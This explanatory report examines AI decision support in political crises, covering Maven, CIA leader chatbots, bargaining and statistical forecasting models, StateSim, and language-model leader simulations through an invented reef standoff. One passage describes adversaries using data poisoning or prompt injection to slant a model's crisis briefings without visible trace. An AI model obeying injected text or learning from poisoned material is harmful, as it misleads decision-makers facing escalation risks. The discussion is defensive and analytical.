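# AI decision support in political crises: how far it can model political behaviour, and where it fails

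## What AI decision-support systems do in a political crisis

An AI decision-support system is software that analyses data and offers forecasts, options or recommendations to the people who formally make the decisions. Armed forces and intelligence agencies already use such systems, mostly to sort information and plan military operations. Vendors and officials have also proposed them for parts of crisis planning, which means preparing and comparing courses of action before or during a confrontation between states. Crisis planning is a harder task for the software because the outcome depends on what other governments choose to do.

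Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco (2026) concede in *Beyond Targeting* that the literature has no single clean definition of an AI decision-support system. They describe a system by six functions: it takes in many kinds of data, generates insights for a particular user, lets users build their own displays, automates steps in carrying out a decision, shares one body of knowledge among many people and connects to existing software. In their policy memo *AI Decision Support Systems*, Rosen and Anderson-Samways put the recommendation at the centre. In their example, the software presents a ranked list of targets with confidence levels and sources, and an analyst picks one and asks for ways to strike it.

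AI decision-support software can do four jobs in a political crisis, and it has to get different things right for each: describing the situation, forecasting events, simulating how an actor will respond, and ranking options.

### One standoff, four jobs

In an invented case, Northland claims a reef where Southland keeps a small garrison. One morning eleven Northland coast guard ships surround the reef and turn back the supply boat. The garrison has food for three weeks, and Southland's cabinet wants advice.

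Decision-support software can first describe the situation by merging satellite images, ship transponder signals, intercepted radio traffic and press statements into one map that updates as reports come in. Most of this information concerns physical objects, so a patrol aircraft can expose a mistake within hours. Labelling what the map shows also requires political judgment. Whether Northland's eleven ships amount to a blockade or an exercise depends on what its government intends, which cameras can't record.

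Forecasting assigns a probability to a defined event happening by a given date, such as a 15% chance that Northland's ships open fire within two weeks. The forecast may come from a statistical model of past disputes, which bases the probability on how often similar disputes ended in shooting. It may also come from a language model, an AI system trained on large amounts of text that produces text in reply to a prompt. Researchers can check a forecasting method with a backtest, in which they run it on past events with the outcomes hidden.

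The cabinet, though, needs to know what Northland's president will do if Southland sends a frigate to escort the next boat. The 15% forecast doesn't cover this, because it averages over everything Southland might do. So the planners turn to a simulated leader, a software agent that plays a particular political leader or government and is now usually a language model with a profile. They can ask it a single question, or set several agents against one another in a wargame, a structured simulation of a conflict in which human or software players choose moves in turn. The output of these simulations is entirely political behaviour. It is much harder to check than a forecast, because the planners will see Northland's real response to at most one Southland move, the one Southland actually makes.

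Ranking the options requires an objective function, the rule by which a system scores outcomes. In its simplest form the score of an option is a sum over the possible responses:

score(option) = Σ P(response | option) × value(option, response)

In a made-up example, sending the escort is worth +10 to Southland if Northland lets it pass and −50 if Northland fires, while offering talks is worth +1 either way. With a 20% chance of firing, the escort scores (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 50) = −2, so talks rank first. With a 10% chance, it scores (0.9 × 10) − (0.1 × 50) = +4 and ranks first instead. The order changes at 15%, and probably no one can estimate a president's readiness to shoot that precisely. The ranking also depends on the values assigned to the outcomes. If the chance of firing stays at 20% but the shooting counts as −30, the escort scores +2 and ranks first again. A ranked list may therefore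 rest on a guess about one person and a judgement about how bad a clash would be. A wrong guess can lead to escalation, a rise in the intensity or scope of a confrontation, up to the use of nuclear weapons. When a language model writes its ranking in prose, the ranking still depends on the guess and the judgement, but they are harder to find because there is no visible formula.

Researchers have classified these systems in other ways. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, sort proposed military uses into situational awareness, planning and execution, and prediction, and they note that vendors' products often cross these categories. Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht (2025), in *Integrators at War*, sort systems by the seniority of the person whose work the software takes over, from the junior worker who spots a vehicle in an image to the senior analyst who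 writes scenarios and recommends a course of action. Neither scheme has a separate category for imitation. This report gives it one because a system's success at finding ships is no evidence that it can imitate a president.

### The Maven Smart System

The best-known American system, Project Maven, is mostly descriptive. It began in 2017 as a Pentagon effort to label drone imagery. Google, the original technology partner, left in 2018 after employee protests, and the data-analysis company Palantir took over and built a full command platform, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). In Palantir's demonstrations, the platform draws on more than 150 sources, including satellite images, radar and intercepted signals. Image-recognition software puts yellow boxes around possible targets and blue outlines around friendly forces and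 no-strike zones, and another component proposes a weapon for each target. The platform has also reportedly incorporated Claude, the language model of the AI company Anthropic. Palantir maintains that its software makes no lethal decisions and that people select and approve targets, according to *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), a Reuters report published by Newsmax.

*More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports that, according to a senior Pentagon official speaking at a conference, Maven had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September. The growth came during the 2026 campaign against Iran, in which officials credit the system with faster targeting. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered the department to make Maven a program of record, which brings stable long-term funding. *US Marine Corps makes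 Maven available service-wide* (Terrill, 2026) reports that the Marine Corps has since opened it to all its commands, including reserves; before October, only certain units had it, and only on a secret-level network. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's AI chief, told Edwards (2026), in *Cameron Stanley*, that Maven now supports logistics, readiness and budgeting as well as targeting.

In these accounts, Maven locates things and matches resources to them. It also ranks options when it pairs weapons with targets, but the ranking depends largely on physical facts, such as where a vehicle is and what a munition can reach. A decision-support system could also deal with political behaviour. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco write that one might warn a senior commander of unusual adversary behaviour and suggest ways to mitigate or deter it, and a suggestion about deterrence includes a claim about how the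 other side will react. How far Maven itself does this is hard to judge from outside. Even though they had direct access to the system, they describe their knowledge of current systems as limited, partly because of classification.

### The CIA's simulated leaders

Imitation also has a public example. In January 2025 the New York Times reported that the Central Intelligence Agency had spent two years developing a tool that lets analysts talk to virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers. The Star's reprint, *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025), is dated 20 January. It refers to Donald Trump as president-elect and mentions the confirmation hearing of John Ratcliffe, his choice to run the agency, so the reporting dates from shortly before the inauguration. Stories from 2026 that present the chatbots as new appear to be based on this article, and if so, they are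 not evidence of a newer or better tool.

CIA analysts have written profiles of foreign leaders since long before this tool existed. CSIS's *Intelligence Advantage*, which draws on declassified assessments and other records from 1961 to 1987, describes the "visit piece", a paper for the US president on what a visiting leader wanted and what kind of person he was. A chatbot lets an analyst put questions to a profile of this kind.

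The Times article doesn't show how accurate the tool is, because it doesn't compare a virtual leader's answers with what the real leader later did. The article is about the CIA's drive to work more easily with technology companies, and the one official it quotes on the tool, the agency's chief technology officer Nand Mulchandani, praised it as an example of cheap, fast deployment. GZERO Media's *Can the CIA’s AI chatbot get inside the minds of world leaders?* noted that the agency, unusually, wanted the public to know about the project. The Times article presents analysts, not policymakers, as the tool's users.

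Osiris, an earlier CIA tool, writes annotated summaries of public and commercially available material and answers follow-up queries. Thousands of analysts across the 18 US intelligence agencies were using it by May 2024. Mulchandani told Fortune (2024) that analysts must be able to mark "with absolute certainty where the information comes from". A summary can meet that standard by citing a document, but there is no document to cite when a virtual president answers a question that nobody has put to the real one.

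### Use at the political level

Public reporting on Maven and the CIA's tools covers analysts, commanders and their staffs. It does not show whether a president or cabinet has consulted a simulated leader, or a machine-ranked list of options, during a live confrontation. Academic research does not answer this question either. Müller and colleagues say researchers have paid comparatively little attention to AI for high-level decisions on whether to use force.

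Governments have stated different ambitions for AI decision support, and these go well beyond documented practice. Probasco and colleagues collected official and military statements from several countries. A Russian statement describes a future in which AI eliminates uncertainty in assessing a situation and makes political and military decisions almost absolutely impartial. An Australian statement from 2020 says that high-level strategy is beyond the state of the art and recommends using AI to help the people who make it. Both statements express a hope or a judgement rather than document a system in use.

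AI output can also reach a leader who never uses the software. An analyst reads a machine-written summary, a section chief condenses it, and a minister hears the result as an ordinary briefing. Some US military officials claim to have produced intelligence reports that no human hands touched, according to GZERO Media's *How AI is being used in the Iran war* (2026). A researcher interviewed in Project Ploughshares' *Q&A* says these systems can serve many steps of a long decision process, which makes it hard for outsiders to trace their exact role. In a political crisis, this indirect route may well matter more than a leader's own use of a chatbot, and it leaves less of a record.

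### What trust can mean

Whether a system deserves trust depends on whether it has the property its job requires. A system is accurate when its outputs match what happens, but accuracy is less informative than it sounds. If 5 of every 100 standoffs end in shooting, a program that always predicts peace is right 95% of the time but never gives a warning.

Forecasts are calibrated when their probabilities match how often events occur, so events given a 70% probability happen about 70% of the time. In the same example, a program that assigns 5% to every standoff is perfectly calibrated, but its forecasts don't distinguish the five dangerous standoffs from the rest. A cabinet that must decide about one reef needs a forecast that also makes that distinction.

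A robust system keeps performing well when its inputs or setting change. The usual threat is distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model was trained on and the cases it is used on. Probasco and colleagues give the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape looks different. They also note that models of shopping and traffic began to fail in 2020, when the pandemic changed people's habits. A new president in Northland could cause a model of the country to fail in the same way.

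A simulated leader might have none of these properties and still be useful for exploring possibilities. Suppose the software president proposes that Northland deliver food to the garrison itself, provided Southland asks permission. If no planner had thought of that move, the exercise has been useful, and the cabinet can judge the idea on its merits without estimating its probability. Problems arise when somebody mistakes a list of possible moves for a list of likely ones. Military modellers have faced this ambiguity for decades. Probasco and colleagues report that few combat models other than physics-based ones have ever been adequately validated, but commanders still receive them as an aid to thought.

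### The case for and the case against

Advocates of AI decision support argue that people make bad decisions under pressure. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco cite the mistaken NATO bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and the American airstrike on a hospital in Kunduz in 2015, which happened despite large staffs and rigorous procedures. They argue that software can find patterns people miss, and that it needs no sleep and feels no stress. Their main example is the US Army's XVIII Airborne Corps, which in 2022 used Maven to do targeting work with 20 people that had taken 2,000 in Iraq in 2003. This comparison measures staff effort and does not show that the targets were better chosen.

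Decision-support systems are also meant to give leaders more options. *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process* (Gallitelli, 2025) examines COA-GPT, an experimental system that generates several courses of action, and lists a lighter mental load on commanders and staff among the opportunities AI offers. Software can also counter human blind spots directly. The US intelligence community's research agency runs a programme, REASON, to build tools that challenge analysts' conclusions and so improve their arguments. In Southland, such a tool might prompt officials to question their shared assumption that Northland wants the reef, when its president may only want to look firm before an election.

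Emelia Probasco co-wrote both this optimistic brief and the much more cautious *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*. The two are compatible because the optimism concerns tasks such as targeting and resupply, which involve large volumes of data and regularly repeated steps, while the caution concerns predictions of what people will do. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* points out that weather can be reliably predicted only about a week ahead, even though it follows well-understood physical laws and is densely observed. Human decisions are less well understood and only partly observable. The paper adds that some uncertainty would remain even with perfect data, as it does when guessing an opponent's next move in rock, paper, scissors. Wars are also rare, so there is little to learn from. The Georgetown research centre CSET suggests in its summary of this work that traditional intelligence methods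 can be more valuable for such predictions, because they draw on a richer understanding of context.

Other sceptics worry about the people who receive the system's advice. American commanders insist that humans will always make the final decision, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways argue that the system has already shaped the choice by then, because the officer picks from its list and seldom sees the options it left out. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, makes this worse when time is short. An adversary can exploit the same dependence through data poisoning or prompt injection. Data poisoning means planting false or slanted material where a model will learn from it. Prompt injection means placing text in a document so that a language model reading it treats the text as an instruction. Northland could try either, and Southland's cabinet would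 see a confident briefing with no sign of the tampering.

Müller and colleagues raise a difficulty that better software would not remove. Users of a system that advises on going to war often cannot specify what they want beyond the right advice, and each such decision typically involves a new enemy. They contrast this with cryptography, where users know what they want from a cipher, and when it fails, the enemy reads the message and acts on it. If Southland fires first because its software read the eleven ships as preparation for an attack, nobody can find out what those ships would otherwise have done.

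## How software represents leaders and states

Southland's cabinet wants to know how Northland's government will act, and any program that helps needs a stand-in for that government. Modellers have four main methods. They can reduce each faction to a few numbers and calculate where the factions will settle, or they can leave leaders out and search many countries' records for conditions that tend to precede violence. They can also build an artificial leader by hand, with weighted values and a rule for choosing among actions. In the newest method, they give a language model a written profile of the leader and have it generate the leader's next move. All four methods rely on somebody's political judgement at an identifiable step, and the result often depends heavily on that judgement.

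### Bargaining models

Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, a political scientist at New York University, has forecast political decisions with bargaining models since around 1980. His method starts with a question whose possible answers fit on a line. For the reef, the question might be how far Northland will push its claim, where 0 means calling the ships home and 100 means seizing the reef. Area experts list every group with influence over the decision. They give each group a position on the line, a capability score for the influence it could exert, and a salience score between 0 and 1 for the share of that influence it would use on this question.

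Suppose three groups in Northland matter. The trade ministry wants to settle at 20, the foreign ministry at 50 and the navy at 90. Their capabilities are 40, 30 and 60, and their saliences are 0.9, 0.5 and 0.3. The navy is the strongest of the three, but the experts believe it is busy elsewhere. The first-pass forecast is the average position, in which each group counts in proportion to its capability times its salience:

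forecast = Σ (position × capability × salience) ÷ Σ (capability × salience)

The weights are 36 for the trade ministry, 15 for the foreign ministry and 18 for the navy. The forecast is therefore (20 × 36 + 50 × 15 + 90 × 18) ÷ 69, or about 45, which means Northland would keep up some pressure but stop well short of seizing the reef.

Another expert thinks the reef is the navy's main concern and raises the navy's salience to 0.9. The navy's weight triples to 54, and the forecast becomes 6,330 ÷ 105, or about 60. The forecast has moved by 15 points because one expert estimated the navy's attention differently, although nothing has changed at the reef.

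Early versions of the model used the weighted median instead. This is the position that no alternative can defeat in a vote where each group's votes equal its weight. With so few groups, the median reacts more abruptly than the average:

| Navy's salience | Navy's weight | Weighted average | Weighted median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 18 | 45 | 20 |
| 0.36 | 21.6 | 47 | 50 |
| 0.60 | 36 | 54 | 50 |
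| 0.90 | 54 | 60 | 90 |

At a salience of 0.30, the trade ministry holds just over half the total weight, so its position wins outright. Raising the salience to 0.36 reduces its share to just under half and moves the median by 30 points. Hardly any expert could justify choosing one value over the other.

The full model then simulates the bargaining. In each round it calculates, for every pair of groups, whether one would gain by challenging the other. The challenger's chance of winning depends on how much weight the remaining groups would put behind each side, and groups tend to back the side closer to their own position. The model weighs the expected gains from a challenge against the expected losses and compares the result with making no challenge. A group that expects to gain makes a demand. A group that faces several demands it can't resist gives in to the one that requires the smallest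 move. The next round starts from the new positions, and the process stops when further rounds would change little.

The output is a predicted settlement and a record of which groups moved and under whose pressure. An adviser can use that record to look for leverage, for instance by testing what would happen if Southland gave the trade ministry a reason to care even more. In *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011), Bueno de Mesquita replaced the older procedure with a game in which groups are unsure how tough the others are. He also added a rating for how readily a group would give up its position to reach an agreement.

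This approach assumes that experts can describe a dispute with a handful of ratings. They have to list everyone who matters and place all the options on a single line. If Northland's president would trade the reef for a fishing treaty, that deal doesn't fit on a line that runs from withdrawal to seizure. Pride or fear can affect the forecast only if an expert has already expressed it as a position or salience rating.

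Publicity for Bueno de Mesquita's work cites an accuracy of about 90% and credits the figure to the CIA. The figure comes from *Factions and Policon* (1987), a since declassified article by Stanley Feder of the CIA. The agency had tried Policon, a commercial version of the model, on political questions in more than 30 countries. Feder put its accuracy at about 90%, but he gave the agency's conventional analyses roughly the same score, so the figure doesn't show that the model was right more often than analysts who worked without it. He said the model's advantage was precision. Its forecasts named a specific outcome, while conventional analyses were often vaguer, and by his count the model's forecasts were exactly right twice as often.

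Outsiders can't easily check the rest of the record or count the misses, because many of the forecasts went to government agencies and corporate clients. One published forecast was a striking success. In 1984 Bueno de Mesquita named Ali Khamenei and Akbar Hashemi Rafsanjani as the likely leaders of Iran after Ayatollah Khomeini, and they took over in 1989. But a single correct forecast doesn't show how often his forecasts are right.

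Critics also doubt that the bargaining rounds improve the model's forecasts much. Robert Thomson, Frans Stokman and colleagues compared several models on disputed European Union legislation in *The European Union Decides* (2006) and found that a simple weighted average of the governments' positions was among the most accurate. If that holds more widely, most of the model's accuracy comes from the experts' numbers. Defenders reply that the model has sometimes been right when it contradicted the experts who supplied those numbers, so it must do more than restate their opinions.

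Silverman, Silverman and colleagues (2020), who built a rival approach, raise a broader objection in *StateSim*. They cite a 2002 paper by the forecasting researcher J. Scott Armstrong for the claim that game theory predicts real conflicts about as well as chance. This objection concerns game theory in general, so it carries less weight against a model whose inputs already contain much expert knowledge about the case.

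### Statistical forecasting from country-months

Statistical forecasting systems don't need ratings of individual leaders. A leading example is ViEWS, the Violence Early-Warning System, run by researchers at Uppsala University and the Peace Research Institute Oslo. Every month they publish forecasts of deaths in armed conflict for up to 36 months ahead.

The basic unit of data is the country-month, a table row that describes one country in one month. The row for Mali in March 2015, for example, would record recent conflict deaths in Mali and in neighbouring countries, along with facts that change more slowly, such as population, income and type of government. The death counts come from the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose staff compile them from news articles and other reports.

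To forecast six months ahead, the modellers match each past row with the number of deaths six months later. They train an algorithm to find combinations of column values that tended to precede heavy violence. A common choice is a random forest, which averages the results of many decision trees, each a series of yes-or-no questions about the row. The modellers then enter the latest row for each country to get its forecast. They repeat the procedure for other horizons and combine several models that use different groups of columns.

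In a simplified example, 400 past country-months closely resemble Northland's current one, and 12 of those were followed six months later by fighting that killed at least 25 people. The forecast probability is 12 ÷ 400, or 3%. A random forest does something similar, but uses the data to determine which similarities matter.

ViEWS estimates the expected number of deaths and the probability that deaths will pass a threshold. It also makes forecasts for squares of territory about 55 kilometres across in Africa and the Middle East. People use judgement when they choose the columns in the data table, code violent events and set the threshold. The forecast depends on the assumption that the patterns of past decades still hold and that the new case resembles the old ones in the ways the table records.

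This kind of forecast could fail to distinguish the most dangerous week of the reef standoff from any other, because eleven ships that turn back a supply boat without killing anyone add nothing to a death count. The table also omits what the president told his admirals.

Using a statistical model to test policies is also risky. An analyst could add peacekeepers to a country's row in the data and run the forecast again. Governments usually send peacekeepers to places that are already violent, so peacekeepers and killings appear together in past data. The model might therefore forecast more deaths after the change, even if peacekeepers save lives. The correlation is useful for predicting where violence will occur, but it doesn't show what effect a decision would have.

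Silverman and his co-authors argue for building artificial leaders mainly because an analyst can't inspect statistical models for the causes of a crisis or use them to try out a response. They call these models black boxes, but concede that the models are faster and more accurate at forecasting unrest. They report that many forecasts from one such system scored well over 90% accuracy in government trials.

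### Hand-built leaders: LeaderSim and StateSim

In the early 2000s, a team under Barry Silverman, an engineer at the University of Pennsylvania, built LeaderSim for the leader-profiling desk of a US intelligence agency. LeaderSim models leaders competing with one another, and it went into service in 2005 inside a diplomatic strategy game called Athena's Prism. The team later expanded it into StateSim by adding followers, ministries and an economy. A StateSim user can build a model of a country, apply diplomatic, military or economic measures to it and watch how the factions react.

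Each artificial leader has three trees of values. The goal tree holds short-term needs, such as gaining power or avoiding vulnerability. The standards tree covers the methods the leader is willing to use, and the preference tree covers the long-term state of the world he wants. All leaders share the same tree structure, but each has his own weights. The weights under any branch add up to 1, and the program multiplies them along the branch to find how much each value counts.

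Many of the values come from the political psychologist Margaret Hermann, who studied 122 national leaders and identified seven traits that affect how they deal with others, including the need for power, distrust of others and bias toward one's own group. She estimates a leader's traits from interview answers and other public statements. A leader counts as high on a trait if his score is at least one standard deviation above the average for all leaders.

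When a leader has to act, the program calculates the expected utility of every available action. It estimates how the action would affect his resources and values, how likely it is to succeed, and which of his friends and enemies it would help or harm. The leader takes the action with the highest expected utility. Meeting a need makes it matter less for a while, and failing to meet it makes it matter more. In Silverman and colleagues' description, the payoff includes emotional value and changes in relationships, which a purely material calculation would leave out.

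A simplified version with invented numbers shows how much the weights matter. Northland's president can board the next supply boat or let it pass. His goals count for 0.6 and his one standard, obeying the rules, counts for 0.4. Within his goals, power counts for 0.7 and safety for 0.3, so the final weights are 0.42 for power, 0.18 for safety and 0.40 for obeying the rules.

| Action | Power | Safety | Rules | Score with goals at 0.6 | Score with goals at 0.7 |
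|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board the boat | +5 | −6 | −3 | −0.18 | +0.29 |
| Let it pass | −2 | +1 | +2 | +0.14 | −0.17 |

The president lets the boat pass under the original weights, but boards it if a profiler weights his goals at 0.7 and his standards at 0.3. StateSim's designers can at least find the number responsible and argue about it, which is the advantage they claim over statistical models. The method assumes that a leader's values, once an expert has measured them, stay stable enough to determine his choices in a situation he has not faced before.

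StateSim's best accuracy test came from ICEWS, a crisis-warning programme funded by DARPA, the Pentagon's advanced research agency. The team hired country experts, built models of Thailand, Bangladesh, Sri Lanka and Vietnam, and trained them on data from 2002 and 2003. A contractor then ran the models to predict five kinds of event, such as coups and rebellions, in every quarter from 2004 to 2006. This produced 240 backtests, each an average of 12 runs. Silverman and colleagues report an accuracy of 88%, a precision of 68% (the share of predicted events that happened) and a recall of 84% (the share of actual events the model predicted).

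These three figures imply that about 52 of the 240 cases were real events. StateSim caught about 44 of them, missed eight and raised roughly 20 false alarms. A program that always predicted "no event" would have been right about 78% of the time, only about ten percentage points below StateSim's 88%. The statistical teams in the same trials did better than StateSim. They also covered some 200 countries, using a few variables, in the time StateSim's builders took to model four.

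StateSim's builders advise using statistical models to find where a crisis is likely, then building a StateSim model to compare responses. The 240 backtests checked whether the model predicted events, but not whether it predicted the effects of a given foreign policy, which it would need to do to compare responses.

An earlier test that came closer to that use compared a simulated Thai prime minister with the real one during the 2004 insurgency in southern Thailand. The team classified each one's actions toward a rebel group as hostile, neutral or friendly. The two patterns matched so closely on a statistical measure that the team treated them as identical. However, the test covered only one leader in one conflict, and with only three categories, many quite different policies would count as the same behaviour.

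Much of the other evidence comes from acceptability tests, in which users judge whether the simulated people behave realistically. StateSim passed three-day tests at seven US Army schools, and several with small groups from the British Ministry of Defence. Soldiers can reasonably judge whether a training exercise feels real, but their approval doesn't show that a simulated government would respond as the real one would. A realistic manner may even make a wrong answer more persuasive.

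Two case studies in the same paper show what the system produces. In September 2020, Barry Silverman took about two hours to build a model of Belarus, where protests had followed a disputed presidential election. The simulated population protested and went on strike, as the real one was doing, but the simulated government, unlike the real one, did not arrest, detain or torture demonstrators. The paper calls the result a reasonable picture apart from that omission, and suggests spending a few minutes adjusting the leader's profile to correct it. But for a foreign government deciding how to help the protesters, repression was perhaps the most important behaviour to get right. An adjustment made after the repression was known is also little evidence of what the model would have predicted beforehand.

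The other case study concerned Latvia. When Latvia had full Western support, the simulated Russia mostly limited itself to economic pressure. When the modellers removed all support, it sent in air and ground forces and overran the country. A Pentagon expert who reviewed the runs found that they matched his own advice. But the designers had given Russia an agent suited to this kind of campaign, which starts with economic pressure and local proxies and can go on to force. The expert's agreement shows that the simulation was consistent with a view of Russia that informed people held, but it is little independent evidence for that view.

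The makers draw ten lessons from two decades of work, and the most practical ones concern speed. At first they paid three experts per country to fill in a questionnaire of 80 tables, and building a model took weeks. Later, when they had modelled several insurgents and military dictators, they found they could reuse those models for new leaders. For example, they could adapt their model of the jihadist leader Abu Musab al-Zarqawi to represent Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Reusing models and importing data automatically from public databases reduced the work to hours. Reuse also assumes that leaders come in a limited number of types, so it suits Southland's planners only if Northland's president fits one of those types.

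Another of the ten lessons is that building a model can teach experts about the country they are modelling. When an expert's description of a country fails to reproduce its past, the expert often finds gaps or contradictions in his beliefs and revises them. Planners could benefit from this even if they never trusted the model's outputs. However, these revisions also make a good fit to history weaker evidence that the model is accurate, since the expert keeps adjusting it until it matches the past. The makers also admit that the imported data can be out of date, so users may have to correct it by hand.

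### Language models with a leader's profile

Language models remove most of this work. StateSim's designers had to specify what a leader could do and assign a value to each result. With a language model, a designer writes a profile and describes the crisis in ordinary prose, and the model generates a response. Southland can offer to share the reef's weather station even if nobody programmed that offer.

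The simulation usually runs in turns. At the start, the designer gives the model a prompt that contains the leader's profile, the state of the crisis and the rules of the game. The model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it calculates a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one, usually by a random draw weighted by those probabilities. The finished text contains a decision, perhaps with reasons. The software records the decision and sends the updated situation to the next simulated leader. After a set number of turns, the researchers have a complete fictional crisis to read and classify.

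The profile determines only a small part of the model's answer. The rest comes from the model's training on speeches, news, histories and novels, and from later training in how to respond to users. A profile might describe Northland's president as distrustful and eager for status. The model then has to use patterns in text about other people to infer how a distrustful president would treat a hungry garrison. That text also contains far more of what leaders say in public than of what they say in private. The method therefore assumes that a short description, combined with those patterns, produces the choices the real person would make.

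The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), a Dutch research institute, has built a platform around this method. According to HCSS's *ARENA* (Agentic Reasoning for Escalation, Negotiation and Analysis), each leader is a generative agent with a five-layer psychological profile based on ratings by political psychologists. The researchers replay one crisis many times with different starting conditions and introduce shocks partway through. They want to learn where a crisis is fragile, which leaders push it toward escalation or restrain it, and which combinations of events are most dangerous.

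In October 2026 the institute published *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself*, a study by Jesse Kommandeur, Chiara Barontini and Tim Sweijs of what might happen if a future ceasefire in Ukraine broke down. It simulates the leaders of Russia, Ukraine, the United States, France, Germany, the United Kingdom and NATO. It combines four triggers for the breakdown with four outside shocks, which range from a Chinese blockade of Taiwan to a cyberattack on Europe's power grid. Each of the 16 combinations ran ten times, for 160 runs in all.

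According to *Know Thy Enemy, Know Thyself* (Willemsen, 2026), the institute's announcement of the study, the findings stress how well the coalition holds together, how individual leaders behave, and the need to prepare for de-escalation as well as escalation. The study also makes seven recommendations to NATO and European governments. An experienced diplomat might well have given the same general advice without a simulation. The simulation could contribute more by identifying a specific combination of trigger and shock that splits the coalition, which planners could then examine by other means.

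HCSS states that ARENA is not a forecasting tool and sensibly offers the findings only as hypotheses for policy discussion, open to challenge and replication. The expert ratings give the profiles a better basis than a designer's impressions would, but they are evidence about the leaders' personalities, not about whether a language model given an accurate profile will decide as the leader would. The ceasefire runs can't test that either, because they simulate a hypothetical breakdown and there is no real outcome to compare them with.

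Giving software a model of a state's priorities may not be enough to make it behave like that state. NSI's *Playing the Adversary* (2026) describes a NATO Arctic wargame in which the simulated Russia tended to behave too rationally, even with a model of its priorities built into the prompts.

### What repeated runs measure

Suppose the simulated Northland escalates in seven of ten runs. This result estimates how often the software escalates with this particular language model, profile, prompt wording and settings. A minister wants to know how likely the real president is to escalate and will naturally take "seven out of ten" as a 70% chance, but the runs don't measure that.

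A technician can make escalation look rare or common by changing the software's settings, without learning anything new about the president. Most language models have a parameter called temperature, which controls how random the choice of each token is. Suppose the model must answer with one word, "hold" or "advance", and at temperature 1 gives them probabilities of 60% and 40%. At temperature T, the software raises each of these probabilities to the power 1/T and rescales them to add up to 1. The chance of "advance" becomes about 31% at a temperature of 0.5 and about 45% at a temperature of 2. Near zero, the model virtually always chooses "hold".

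Running a simulation more times gives a more precise estimate of what the software does, but it doesn't correct errors in how the software represents a leader. If seven of ten runs end in escalation, a standard 95% interval for the software's own escalation rate stretches from about 35% to 93%. After 10,000 runs with the same proportion, it would narrow to roughly 69% to 71%. But if the profile wrongly makes the president reckless, all 10,000 runs share the mistake, and averaging can't remove it.

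The overall escalation rate in a set of simulations also depends on how often each scenario is run. In the HCSS study, each of the four outside shocks appears in 40 runs, because researchers need enough runs of each to compare them. In reality, the four shocks are unlikely to be equally probable. Suppose, purely for illustration, that leaders escalated in 36 of the 40 runs with a Taiwan blockade and in 12 of the 40 runs with each of the other shocks. The overall rate would be 72 out of 160, or 45%. If the blockade had only a 2% chance of being the shock that occurred, the rate weighted by probability would be 0.02 × 90% + 0.98 × 30%, or about 31%. Even this figure assumes that one of the four shocks occurs during the ceasefire crisis and that the simulated leaders respond as the real ones would.

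The design is better suited to comparisons. If escalation is much more common with one shock than with another, while the model and profiles stay the same, the shock probably caused the difference inside the simulation. This comparison uses 40 runs for each shock. Comparing two individual scenarios is harder because each has only ten runs, and a difference of seven escalations to four could easily be chance. When a difference is large, analysts still have to check whether the mechanism behind it makes political sense and whether the difference persists with another language model.

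It may be hard to explain why the agents escalate, even within a simulation. League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, describe a wargame in which AI players controlled two nuclear-armed states with a long-running border dispute. They conclude that nobody yet knows what causes the escalation. It might be the training text, the players' instructions or the crisis the designers wrote. Until researchers can separate these influences, they can't attribute seven escalations in ten runs to the character of the leader in the profile.

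## Leaders who do not act as the model expects

Suppose the simulated president of Northland holds back in nine runs out of ten, but the real president attacks the garrison. Somebody in Southland's cabinet will call him irrational, a word that covers at least four explanations. He may have misread the situation, gambled to avoid a loss, pursued an aim the modellers left out, or tried to be hard to predict. Each implies a different fault in the model and a different policy for Southland.

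### Four explanations for one attack

A simple decision rule shows how the explanations differ. Northland's president values full control of the reef at 100 and losing it at 0, and a war would subtract 10 from either value. If he would win with probability p, an attack is worth 100p − 10 to him. He attacks if that exceeds the value he places on the present standoff. Southland's modellers put the standoff's value at 50, so they expect an attack only if p is above 0.6. They estimate p at 0.5, which makes an attack worth 40, so they predict peace.

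But the president has told his people for years that the whole reef belongs to Northland. He sees the standoff as a loss and values it at only 30, so his threshold is 0.4. At p = 0.5 he attacks. The modellers predicted peace, even though they had the odds, the prize and the cost right.

The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky explained this kind of behaviour with prospect theory, published in 1979. In their account, people judge an outcome by comparing it with a reference point, such as what they have now or what they think is theirs. A loss from that point weighs more than an equal gain, and each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the one before. People therefore tend to play safe when they feel ahead and gamble when they feel behind. By their 1992 estimates, a gain of x has a value of x^0.88 and a loss of x a value of −2.25 × x^0.88.

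Under this formula, the president's threshold depends heavily on his reference point. If he regards the standoff as normal, victory is a gain of 40 and defeat a loss of 60, and he attacks only if p is above about 0.76. If he regards owning the whole reef as normal, the standoff is already a loss of 50. Victory is then a loss of 10, because of the cost of the war, and defeat is a loss of 110. Defeat is 2.2 times as large a loss as the standoff but feels only twice as bad, so his threshold falls to about 0.57. (The calculation leaves out the theory's separate adjustment for how people weigh probabilities.)

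That is only slightly below the modellers' 0.6, so the invented value of 30 implies a much stronger sense of loss than the standard estimates do. The gap between 0.57 and 0.76 is large, though, and comes entirely from what the president regards as his. A president who accepts the standoff is more cautious than the modellers expect, so ignoring prospect theory can make a model's predictions too pessimistic as well as too optimistic.

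Japan's attack on the United States in 1941 is a common example of leaders gambling to avoid a loss. An American oil embargo was draining Japan's strength, and Japan's leaders attacked a country they doubted they could beat in a long war. But leaders who weighed losses no more heavily than gains might have done the same, because Japan's chances worsened with every month they waited. Modellers are unlikely to be able to separate these motives before a decision if historians find it hard to do so afterwards.

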